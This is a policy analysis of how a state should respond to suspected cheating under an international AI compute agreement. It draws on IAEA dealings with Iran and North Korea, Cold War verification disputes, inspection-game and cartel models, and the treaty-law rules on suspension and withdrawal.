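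The IAEA lost much of its access in Iran in February 2021. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board, records that Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had allowed short-notice visits beyond the declared nuclear sites. Iran also stopped telling the agency about new nuclear facilities when it decided to build them. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They could still visit the enrichment plants, but could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere. When the board criticised Iran in June 2022, Iran removed more of the agency's cameras.

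The agency had two grounds for concern. It had found uranium traces at several places that Iran had never declared, which was good evidence that Iran had undeclared nuclear material in the past but little evidence about whether it had a current weapons project. Iran was also enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The agency could measure this stock to within a few kilograms while its inspectors had access to it.

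On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over the undeclared sites amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

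The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants and left the agency unable to track the uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on the day the strikes began, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By late November 2026, the agency had been unable to check the stock for more than 17 months, although its usual detection goal is one month.

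### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany still had a strong means of pressure. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal, any participant could report that Iran was seriously failing to carry it out. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This "snapback" reversed the usual effect of the veto. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so Russia and China could not prevent their return.

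The three governments started the 30 days on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo with Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The European governments did not consider this enough. Two attempts in the Council to prevent or postpone the return of the sanctions failed, and the sanctions came back into force on 27–28 September. Iran, Russia and China maintain that their return had no legal effect.

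The threat of sanctions probably helped to produce the Cairo agreement, since Iran signed it less than two weeks into the 30 days. The agreement restored some access, and Grossi told the board on 19 November that inspectors had returned and visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). A day later the board passed a resolution demanding reports on the uranium stock, and Iran declared the agreement terminated. Inspections at undamaged sites had continued for several weeks after the sanctions returned, so the sanctions alone do not explain why Iran ended the agreement. But the European governments had by then carried out their strongest threat and could offer little in exchange for further access.

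### Iran's position in late 2026

In February 2026 the IAEA used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency had to stop its work in Iran a second time.

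An interim agreement between the United States and Iran raised hopes in June. Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Earlier that month, the board had voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information and access. Its resolution, which has the same title as the IAEA report it responded to, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), also said that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally.

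On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. The formal ground was the finding of June 2025, which concerned the old uranium traces. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* distinguishes this from the newer dispute over the bombed sites. (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and links it to the bombed sites, but the board's own text gives 12 June 2025.)

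The referral has had little visible effect. China and Russia voted against it and can veto any new measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In October, Grossi appealed to the Council for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, he instead suggested "incremental steps" to let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

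At the board's meeting that month, Grossi reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, replied on 29 November that the agency could not demand access to those sites while refusing to condemn the attacks on them (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

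Iran was still a member of the NPT at that point. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quoted a senior lawmaker on 23 November as saying that members of parliament had drafted bills to leave the treaty and could pass them quickly once the state decided to withdraw. Lawmakers have said similar things before, so this may be a threat meant to deter further pressure, but withdrawal could also become policy at short notice.

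The strikes have made Iran's refusal harder to interpret. A report on where the uranium is would help inspectors, but an attacker could also use it to choose targets. After being bombed, an innocent state may refuse nearly as often as a guilty one, so a refusal is weak evidence of a weapons project. Likewise, if State A threatened to destroy a suspected data centre, it would learn much less from State B's refusal to let inspectors in.

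### When pressure worked

| Case | Evidence at the start | What the accuser sought | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Strong on location, disputed on purpose | Dismantling | 6 years | Admission and dismantling |
| Threshold Test Ban | Weak, with a disputed correction | Measurements at test sites | 6 years from the formal charge | Joint experiment and new protocol |
| Soviet biological weapons | Weak in 1980, strong after a defection | Explanations, then visits | About 15 years | Partial admission, no access to military sites |
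| North Korea | Strong on a false declaration, weak on the amount | Inspection of two sites | 31 days to notice, 20 months to a deal | Freeze, then withdrawal in 2003 |
| Iran | Strong on past material, weak on current intentions | Access to sites and uranium | More than 17 months since the strikes | Unresolved |

The strength of the evidence does not explain these results by itself. The evidence against North Korea was much better than the evidence on Soviet nuclear tests, yet only the dispute over the tests ended with more access. Accusers need good evidence to know which places to ask about, as Pasechnik's information showed, but a state with something to hide may respond to a precise request by refusing access.

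What the inspected state would lose by telling the truth seems to matter more. Soviet officials who had kept to the 150-kiloton limit could only gain from an accurate measurement. At Krasnoyarsk, they had to give up an expensive radar that had never worked and accept some embarrassment. North Korea would have had to reveal how much plutonium it had made, and the Russian military would have had to expose laboratories and people it wanted to protect. Access is thus easiest to obtain when the suspicion is wrong or the violation has little remaining value, so State A should expect the most resistance in the cases that worry it most.

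The inspected state also needs a benefit that it will receive only if it cooperates. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and the United States made the radar an obstacle to it. North Korea agreed to the freeze once it was offered fuel and reactors. The European governments got a promise of access from Iran while they could still call off the sanctions, but found it harder to get more once the sanctions were back. A penalty that State A can lift in stages would give it more to bargain with than one it can use only once.

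Reciprocity helped in the nuclear test dispute, where both sides measured an explosion and neither had to appear guilty. It made the trilateral process harder, because each Western demand exposed a Western laboratory or company to a similar visit. This may be because the test measurements answered a narrow question, while an open-ended right to inspect a laboratory gives both sides much more to worry about.

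Inspected states were most likely to withdraw or cut off access when they faced both a public demand and a threat to their security. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal during large military exercises and before the board's deadline had run out. Iran cut off most access after it was bombed. Neither had much reason to believe that an honest answer would end the hostility. But a private approach with no deadline risks delay, as when the Soviet Union drew out the arguments over Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk for years.

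Those delays did limited harm in the radar case because the radar was years from completion and anyone could watch the work from space. State A would rarely have that much time. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 29 days, less than the month between Blix's request and North Korea's notice. State A and State B would therefore need to settle the terms of access before a dispute. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends starting with a limited verification system whose legal powers would let the parties close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. He notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

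### What five cases cannot show

Pressure clearly succeeded in two of the five cases, but the sample is too small and selective to show how often it works in general. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 5% to 85%. These cases are famous because the disputes were serious and public. Wasil and colleagues mention that the United States and Russia resolved their disputes under the first START treaty through diplomacy and the treaty's own commission. Few people remember those disputes, and a list that included every such dispute would probably make quiet pressure look more successful.

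The five cases are also not independent. Both clear successes, and the first visits to Soviet biological laboratories, came while Gorbachev was trying to end the Cold War. His change of policy may explain all three better than anything the United States did about verification. The same American demands might have failed under a different Soviet leader, or milder ones might have succeeded under Gorbachev.

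The cases also do not show what would have happened without the pressure. North Korea might have left the NPT anyway once it had enough plutonium, and the request for a special inspection may only have brought the decision forward. Two military campaigns, a long economic conflict, domestic politics and the demands for access have all influenced Iran's conduct since June 2025, and evidence from one country is not enough to separate their effects.

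Finally, the historical record contains only the cheating that somebody discovered. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest widely adopted nuclear verification systems, but these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier and weaker nuclear inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The Soviet biological programme shows how long a violation can stay hidden. In 1988, the available evidence was an unproven accusation about an anthrax outbreak and an official explanation that blamed bad meat, while the largest biological weapons programme ever built was still running.

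## Weighing whether to stay, investigate or leave

State A must choose without knowing which of these histories its own case will resemble, but a simple model can show what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that State B is committing a significant violation, given all the evidence so far. Let C be State A's loss if it stays while State B cheats, and let R be its loss if it leaves and the two states return to a race. If both sides keep the agreement, State A's loss is zero.

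Staying costs State A pC on average. Leaving costs R whether or not State B was cheating. State A therefore does better to leave when

pC > R, which means p > R ÷ C.

If C is 100 and R is 30, the threshold is 30%. These values and the ones below are illustrative. Leaving can make sense even when cheating is less likely than not. If State A leaves when the probability of cheating is 35%, it is probably abandoning an honest partner, but it avoids the risk of a loss more than three times as large as the one it accepts.

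### Adding an investigation

State A can also investigate first, then leave if the investigation raises an alarm and stay if it doesn't. Suppose an investigation lowers State A's payoff by 2, catches cheating 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

- If State B is cheating, State A leaves 80% of the time and loses 30, and stays 20% of the time and loses 100. The average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44.
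- If State B is honest, State A leaves by mistake 5% of the time. The average is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

The expected loss is

2 + 44p + 1.5(1 − p) = 3.5 + 42.5p.

The loss from investigating is less than the 100p from staying when p is above 3.5 ÷ 57.5, or about 6%, and less than the 30 from leaving when p is below 26.5 ÷ 42.5, or about 62%. Investigating is therefore the best choice when p is between about 6% and 62%. It helps most when p is 30%, where staying or leaving would lose 30 and investigating would lose about 16.

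Under these limits, State A would stay if a good monitoring system raises no alarm, because the chance of cheating, calculated earlier with Bayes' rule, is then 2.3%. If a weak system raises no alarm, the chance is 7.6%, just high enough to justify an investigation. If the good system raises an alarm, the chance is 64%, just high enough to justify leaving at once.

An investigation also takes time, and a cheating State B can use that time to finish its training run or move its chips. If the delay adds 20 to State A's loss whenever State B is cheating, the expected loss from investigating becomes 3.5 + 62.5p, and the range of p where investigating is best narrows to about 9% to 42%. If the delay adds more than about 46, investigating is never the best choice.

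The quality of the investigation matters as much as its speed. If an investigation has a 30% chance of detecting cheating and delay causes no loss, investigating is best only between 16% and 34%. If a weak investigation also gives a cheater time worth 20, State A should skip it and choose between staying and leaving. This is a problem when State A can no longer tell what State B is doing, because a weak investigation may be the only kind it can carry out.

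### Waiting, and being able to come back

Sometimes State A can learn the truth by waiting. Suppose State B has agreed to open a suspicious building in three months, and the visit will show whether it is cheating. If it is, State A again loses 20 from the delay, then 30 from leaving afterwards, so its average loss from waiting is 50p. Waiting is therefore better than leaving immediately for any p below 60%, twice the original threshold of 30%. The threshold is higher because leaving immediately gives up the chance to act on better information. If no better information is coming, State A loses 20p on average by waiting three months and faces the same decision at the end.

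The value of waiting also depends on whether State A could reverse its exit. Suppose that if State A left an honest State B, it would soon discover its mistake and could rejoin after losing only 10. Its expected loss from leaving now is 30p + 10(1 − p), which is lower than its expected loss from staying once p exceeds 12.5%. A state can reasonably act on weaker evidence if it can reverse the action, which is the basic argument for suspending obligations before withdrawing. Rejoining may be difficult, though, if State B has meanwhile built sites it does not want to declare.

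### What makes the losses larger or smaller

C depends mostly on how long a lead lasts. If State A could catch up within months of discovering a secret training run, C might be 40, and State A should not leave until p reaches 75%. If even a small lead would become permanent, C might be 1,000, and the threshold would fall to 3%.

Faster progress raises C, because each month of undetected cheating puts State B further ahead. It also makes investigating riskier, because warning time runs out sooner. But it probably raises R as well, by making an open race more dangerous. So rapid progress alone doesn't mean a government should be quicker to leave; that depends on which of the two losses has grown more.

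R depends on how State A expects to do in the race. A state that is ahead may expect to win and put R at 15. A state that is behind may put it at 60. With C at 100 for both, and the original investigation available, they should act quite differently:

| State A's position | Stay if p is below | Investigate if p is between | Leave if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead (R = 15) | 4% | 4% and 39% | 39% |
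| Original example (R = 30) | 6% | 6% and 62% | 62% |
| Behind (R = 60) | 14% | 14% and 85% | 85% |

At 10%, the leader would investigate and the follower would do nothing. At 50%, the leader would leave while the follower would still be asking for inspections. Neither would have misread the evidence. But the follower may see the leader's exit as an excuse to resume a race it expects to win, and the leader may see the follower's patience as complacency.

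The leader's C may also be lower, since a state with a comfortable lead can absorb some cheating. If its C were 50 and its R 15, the simple threshold for leaving would return to 30%. A narrow lead gives less protection, so the leader's and follower's thresholds are then likely to differ.

The two governments may also disagree about who is ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months. The essay leaves open whether the gap will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether China would recognise that it was about to be dominated. China already leads in other areas, including electricity generation, batteries and industrial robots. In a reply to the essay, one of the plan's contributors accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up,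 but argued that the United States would then have more, because the party that is falling behind generally wants a deal more.

If both governments think they are ahead, both will put R too low, and the agreement will be more fragile than either realises. It may survive quite serious doubts if both think they are behind.

### Whether State B wants to cheat

So far p has been a number that State A estimates, but State B chooses whether to cheat, and its choice depends partly on the monitoring. Suppose State B gains something if its cheating goes undetected and pays a penalty if State A catches it. Cheating is a bad bet when d × penalty is greater than (1 − d) × gain, which means

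d > gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for arms control treaties in general. If State B gains 60 from an undetected violation and loses 40 from a detected one, State A needs a detection probability above 60% to deter it. Monitoring that catches 80% of violations is therefore enough. If monitoring catches only 30%, State A would have to raise the penalty above 140.

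The formula assumes that State B loses its gain when State A catches it. That is reasonable for an illegal radar, which State B would have to tear down, but less so for an AI model that State B has already trained and copied. If State B keeps the gain either way, the condition becomes d > gain ÷ penalty, and a penalty of 40 cannot deter a gain of 60 even if detection is certain. Detecting the violation before State B has trained and copied the model can therefore determine whether deterrence works, as well as giving State A time to respond.

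False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an honest state that sometimes suffers for nothing gains less from staying honest. In Avenhaus's version, the detection probability must exceed

(gain + false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (gain + penalty).

If an honest State B loses 20 from a false alarm, and false alarms happen 5% of the time, the requirement rises only from 60% to 61%. If State B loses 35 from each false alarm and expects false alarms half the time, the requirement rises to 77.5%.

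This condition can make p change suddenly, even when monitoring gets only modestly worse. Suppose the requirement is 60% and the detection probability falls from 65% to 55%. Cheating then goes from an expected loss to an expected gain for State B, so State A should raise its estimate of p substantially. Since State A does not know State B's gain or penalty exactly, it should probably treat the requirement as a range and start to worry before the detection probability reaches the bottom of it.

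### Inspection games

An inspector usually has too few inspections to check everything, and the other side adapts to where and when the inspector looks. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus traces the first serious work on it to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of the problem. He illustrates the basic difficulty with the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If every passenger paid, the operator would save money by sacking its inspectors, but then passengers would stop paying. Neither side has a choice that is always best, so each ends up acting partly at random.

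In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or suspicious tremors under a nuclear test ban. In the version that became standard, the inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count how many are left.

A small example shows why that matters. State A has one inspection to use in the next two months. State B gains 1 from a violation that State A misses and loses 1 if an inspection catches it. If State A tosses a coin to choose the month, State B can wait to see whether the inspectors come in the first month. If they do, it cheats safely in the second. If they don't, it knows they will come in the second month and complies. Waiting gains State B 0.5 on average.

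State A does better if it inspects in the first month only a third of the time. If State B cheats straight away, it has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 1, an average gain of one third. If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspection has already been used, so its average gain is again one third. Holding the inspection back more often cuts State B's expected gain from a half to a third, because the inspection deters cheating only until it is used.

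*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the analysis to several violations with different rewards. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. Under von Stengel's assumptions, the inspector's best strategy is the same however many violations have gone undetected. This helps State A, which would not know how many it had missed. If it had three inspections for twelve months and State B's gains and penalties were equal, von Stengel's formula would have it inspect in the first month with a probability of 22%, slightly below the 25% from spreading inspections evenly. He assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in the same period and that getting caught ends the game. The first assumption is optimistic for AI, because inspectors who visit one data centre learn little about the others.

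State A can also gain by announcing its strategy. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler 1966), the inspector publishes the probabilities of inspection in advance, but not the dates. The other side has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to cheat in reply. Von Stengel finds that with a binding announcement of this kind, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain, but without one it sometimes cheats.

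The words "as long as any inspections remain" point to a weakness in fixed quotas. If State A had a yearly allowance of short-notice visits, as suggested earlier, State B could cheat freely from the day State A used its last visit until the end of the year. Renewing the allowance at random dates would close that gap, because State B could never be sure that State A had no visits left.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

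When alarms may be false, State A could wreck the agreement by imposing penalties after every one, but ignoring them all would weaken deterrence.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses the same problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly produced too much, or only that demand fell. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then resume the cartel.

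No firm in the model ever cheats, because each calculates that the extra profit would not be worth the higher risk of setting off a price war. The firms can all work this out, so they know that a low price was the result of weak demand, but they have the price war anyway. If they let a low price pass because they knew no one had cheated, each firm would see that overproducing no longer risked a price war, and cooperation would collapse.

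Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then spend a fifth of their time in price wars and have about one a year. The figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

State A can use the same reasoning to decide how long to suspend its obligations after an alarm. Suppose that the agreement is worth 10 a month to State B, which loses this benefit during a suspension, and that a month of cheating would bring State B an extra 30. Monitoring raises an alarm in 5% of honest months and 80% of months with cheating. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a suspension by 75 percentage points. To be deterred, State B must lose at least 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 from a suspension, so the suspension has to last at least four months.

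A suspension of T months costs State B

10T ÷ (1 + 0.05T).

This is a little less than 10 a month, because false alarms would have taken some of those months anyway. (The formula gives later months the same weight as earlier ones.) Five months cost State B exactly 40. Weaker monitoring requires much longer suspensions:

| Chance of detecting a month of cheating | Shortest suspension that deters it | Share of time suspended if nobody cheats |
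|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 months | 20% |
| 50% | 10 months | 33% |
| 30% | 30 months | 60% |
| 20% | Permanent exit | The agreement ends after 20 months on average |

Below 20%, even a threat of permanent exit would not deter State B. Where monitoring is good, though, permanent exit is far more punishment than State A needs, and a single false alarm would end the agreement. With a 5% false-alarm rate each month, such an agreement would have only a 16% chance of lasting three years, even if both sides were honest. A five-month suspension deters State B just as well and leaves the agreement in place afterwards.

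For this to work, State A would have to fix the length of the suspension in advance, resume on time, and carry out the suspension even when it privately believed that State B was innocent. The last condition would be hard for a government to explain to its own public, let alone to State B. It would help to investigate before the suspension began, if that could rule out some false alarms without letting State B avoid suspension for real violations.

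Later theory casts doubt on mild punishments for doubtful evidence. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post on this literature, quotes the economist David Pearce, who wrote that punishing a wider range of signals less severely will usually be less efficient, because the wider range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well. State A might therefore do better to require stronger evidence before suspending. Suppose a stricter standard detected cheating in only 60% of months but cut false alarms to 1%. A suspension of about five and a half months would still deter State B, and two honest states would spend 5% of their time suspended instead of 20%.

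Green and Porter's cartel model assumes a stable industry in which a firm that cheats for a week makes some extra money and still faces the same rivals afterwards. Under an AI agreement, however, if one secret training run could give State B a lasting advantage, there would be no later period in which to punish it. Temporary suspensions therefore suit violations that bring a modest gain each month, such as late declarations or a slow build-up of hidden chips, but are poorly suited to a violation that could give a state a lasting advantage.

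### If nobody can measure p

The most obvious objection is that State A cannot measure the probability of cheating. Its analysts may say 10%, 30% or 50% depending on which intelligence they trust, and the decimal places in the calculations above would then imply more precision than the estimates support.

State A often doesn't need a precise estimate of p, the probability of cheating. In the first example, investigating was the best choice for any p from 6% to 62%, so analysts whose estimates ranged from 10% to 50% would still recommend the same action. State A can also calculate how likely cheating would have to be to justify leaving, then ask whether anyone involved believes it is that likely. But when delay was harmful, the upper limit fell to 42%, and an analyst who put p at 50% would recommend leaving. The disagreement about p would then affect the decision, and the analysts would have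 to resolve it outside the model.

### Catastrophic losses

Another objection is that averages are a poor guide when one outcome is catastrophic. A government might refuse to accept even a small chance of permanent defeat, or of losing control of AI altogether, regardless of the average. If C is very large, almost any suspicion seems to justify leaving.

This argument is flawed because leaving may also end in catastrophe. Suppose that staying while State B cheats carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and that an open race carries a 3% chance. If State A only wants to minimise the risk, it should leave when p exceeds 3 ÷ 10, which is 30% again. A worse catastrophe would not change that figure, because both choices risk the same catastrophe.

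State A could instead refuse any option with more than a 2% chance of catastrophe. Leaving exceeds that limit. Staying is within it as long as p is no more than 20%, and investigating with the original detection and false-alarm rates is within it up to a p of about 44%. A cautious rule can therefore favour staying. It would favour leaving if a government thought a race carried little risk of catastrophe and a cheating rival carried a lot. I expect the main disagreement to be about those two estimates, and no formula can settle it.

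### Doubt as a pretext

A government that wants to leave for other reasons can use pessimistic assumptions, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did, to push p above the threshold and present its exit as the result of a calculation. Officials who negotiated the agreement may have the opposite bias and be slow to admit that it is failing.

A government's willingness to investigate is a partial test of whether its doubts are honest. A government with honest doubts in the middle of the range gains a great deal from a good investigation. In the first example, refusing one at p = 30% would lose almost 14 units, nearly half the loss from leaving. State B can therefore test State A's sincerity by offering the inspection that State A says it needs. If State A refuses a quick and informative inspection, other governments have reason to suspect that verification was not its main concern. The test fails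 when delay would do serious harm or the inspection would reveal little, and a government looking for a pretext to leave will claim that both are true.

A body outside the government could judge such claims. Daley proposes a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust. It would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and their margins of uncertainty. He accepts that the panel would achieve nothing if the parties did not trust it. But a government would find it harder to claim a 50% chance of cheating if the panel had just published a range of 5% to 15%.

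### Leaving because the other side might

State A may also leave an agreement that both sides are keeping, because it fears that State B will leave first and get a head start. Suppose State A loses 30 if it leaves first and 45 if State B does. If State A is not worried about cheating, it should leave first only if it thinks State B is more than 67% likely to leave. If it also sees a 10% chance that State B will stay in and cheat, in which case State A would lose 100 as before, that threshold drops to 44%. State B makes the same calculation about State A, so a rumour that one side is preparing to leave can give both a reason to leave.

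*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this danger is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see this, but warning of a dangerous advance in AI would come from experts who often disagree. The essay also argues that a state might deliberately end the arrangement to gain an advantage. Under Plan A, each side could disable much of the other's computing, and China might gain from a mutual shutdown if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. An American politician who foresaw this might oppose the deal from the start. According to the essay, the plan also has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to a shutdown. The contributor who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that openness about research combined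 with mutual vulnerability would still be better than no deal.

The best remedy is to make leaving first less valuable. If State A would lose 33 instead of 45 when State B left first, leaving early would make sense for State A only if it were at least 91% sure that State B was going to leave, or 61% sure with the same 10% chance of cheating. A notice period would help if monitoring continued throughout it, because neither side could secretly prepare for the race while the other still kept to the limits. Each government could also check rumours about the other's preparations before acting on them.

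## Exit clauses: grounds, notice and who decides

A government that has decided to stop complying needs a lawful way to do it. If State A stops without one, it breaks the agreement itself and gives State B a reason to leave. State A's legal options depend mostly on what it can prove.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but treats many of its rules as customary law, which binds all states.

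### The legal routes

The simplest way for State A to leave is to use the agreement's own exit clause, which frees it from its obligations once it has given the required notice and the notice period has ended. If an agreement has no such clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that no party may withdraw, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, a state must give at least 12 months' notice. The parties can also end a treaty at any time if they all consent.

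A right to withdraw normally covers the whole treaty, so states that want the option of partial withdrawal have to write it into the agreement. Without such a clause, State A could not, for instance, stop announcing its training runs but keep the mutual chip counts.

If State A can prove a material breach, Article 60 lets it suspend a two-party treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it. Whether a breach is material depends on how important the violated provision is. The duty to declare large runs is essential to the two-state agreement, so on a literal reading a single undeclared run just over the threshold would be a material breach. Lawyers disagree about this, and the Restatement, an influential American reference work on law, requires the violation itself to be significant.

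If one member of an agreement with many members breaches it, the others can suspend or end it together only if they are unanimous. A state especially affected by the breach can suspend the agreement between itself and the violator. Any other member can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as a great power's secret frontier training run probably would.

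Article 65 makes this route slow. State A must notify State B of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency". If State B objects, as it surely would, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. After 12 months without one, either can ask for conciliation. Appointing the conciliators could take four months and their report another 12, and their conclusions would not be binding. The process could last 28 months from the objection, while a cluster of 10,000 chips would finish a threshold run in under ten months. The conciliation rules would not even apply between the United States and China, because the United States is not a party to the convention and China has a reservation to them. An agreement between the two would need its own, faster procedure.

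Under Article 45, State A can also lose the right to invoke a breach if it knows of the breach but acts as if the treaty were working normally. A government that investigates quietly for a year should therefore state in writing that it reserves its rights.

Countermeasures are a quicker response to a violation. Under customary rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a wronged state may temporarily stop performing one of its own obligations to make the violator comply. It must first ask the violator to comply, keep its response proportionate and reversible as far as possible, and resume performance once the violation ends. Countermeasures suit breaches too minor to justify suspending the treaty, such as late declarations. But they require an actual violation. If State A withholds its reports because it suspects State B of a violation, and State B turns out to be innocent,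 State A has broken the agreement.

None of this helps much when State A can no longer tell whether State B is complying, because State A cannot show a breach. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen, affects an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Better ways to hide a training run would limit what State A can learn without changing its own duties. State A could hardly call the change unforeseen either, since experts have been predicting it for years.

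That leaves the exit clause or a right to suspend written into the agreement. For example, the agreement might allow either party to suspend its declarations if the monitoring system failed an agreed test. The Vienna Convention permits suspension whenever a treaty provides for it, but the parties must not obstruct the treaty's resumption. State A could therefore stop sending declarations, but it should not remove the sensors, because that could obstruct resumption.

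An agreement can also expire on a fixed date. A state that wants to leave then doesn't have to act or explain itself, as it would under an agreement of unlimited duration, and a state that wants to continue has to persuade the other. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) warns that AI developers who expect no renewal can use the remaining time to prepare for a race, and that lobbyists can organise around the expiry date.

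### If the deal is only political

The understandings between the United States and China on AI so far are political promises, and the Vienna rules do not apply to those. A state can leave by announcing it or by quietly ceasing to comply. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also rested on political commitments, so the United States could leave it without a treaty notice period.

A political deal is easier to make and change than a treaty. An American president can make one without the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and officials can adjust a FLOP threshold without amending a treaty. But State A has fewer legal remedies if State B cheats. State B would have violated no legal obligation, so State A could not lawfully break a trade treaty in response. It could only withhold benefits that it did not legally owe. The parties can still promise to give notice, and a government that ignored the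 promise would lose some credibility.

### The supreme-interests clause

Most major arms control treaties contain a supreme-interests clause. The version in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lets a party withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council, and describe the events.

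The words "if it decides" let the withdrawing state judge for itself whether the events were extraordinary and the interests supreme, and no court or council has to agree. Other states can argue that the events had nothing to do with the treaty, or that the withdrawing state is acting in bad faith. Many governments do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, as Finke notes, but their disagreement did not keep its reactors under inspection.

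States accept this because few would join a security treaty that let others decide whether they could protect themselves. The evidence may also be too secret to show to a court. Finke expects that AI agreements will also need a plausible way out because governments are likely to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. If they felt trapped, they would be more likely to cheat.

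State A could invoke the clause even if no one had cheated, because the monitoring system had become useless or a third country was building a dangerous model. The clause is therefore the best existing legal route for a state that can no longer verify compliance.

Domestic law determines who in a government can decide to withdraw. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, the American president could invoke the withdrawal clause of that treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, without consulting Congress. Such a rule makes withdrawal quick but dependent on one person's judgement.

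The notice period is the exit clause's main practical restraint on leaving. Of the five treaties in the table, the terms for the Chemical Weapons Convention come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and those for New START come from Finke. Finke's survey gives a notice period of six months for the NPT, but the treaty requires three. The Open Skies Treaty allows its members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* dates the American withdrawal to 22 November 2020, exactly six months after the United States gave notice.

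| Treaty | Notice | Grounds | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Supreme interests | All parties, UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Supreme interests | All parties, Executive Council, depositary, UN Security Council |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Supreme interests | The other party |
| Open Skies Treaty | 6 months | None required | A depositary and all parties |
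| New START (expired in 2026) | 3 months | Supreme interests | The other party |

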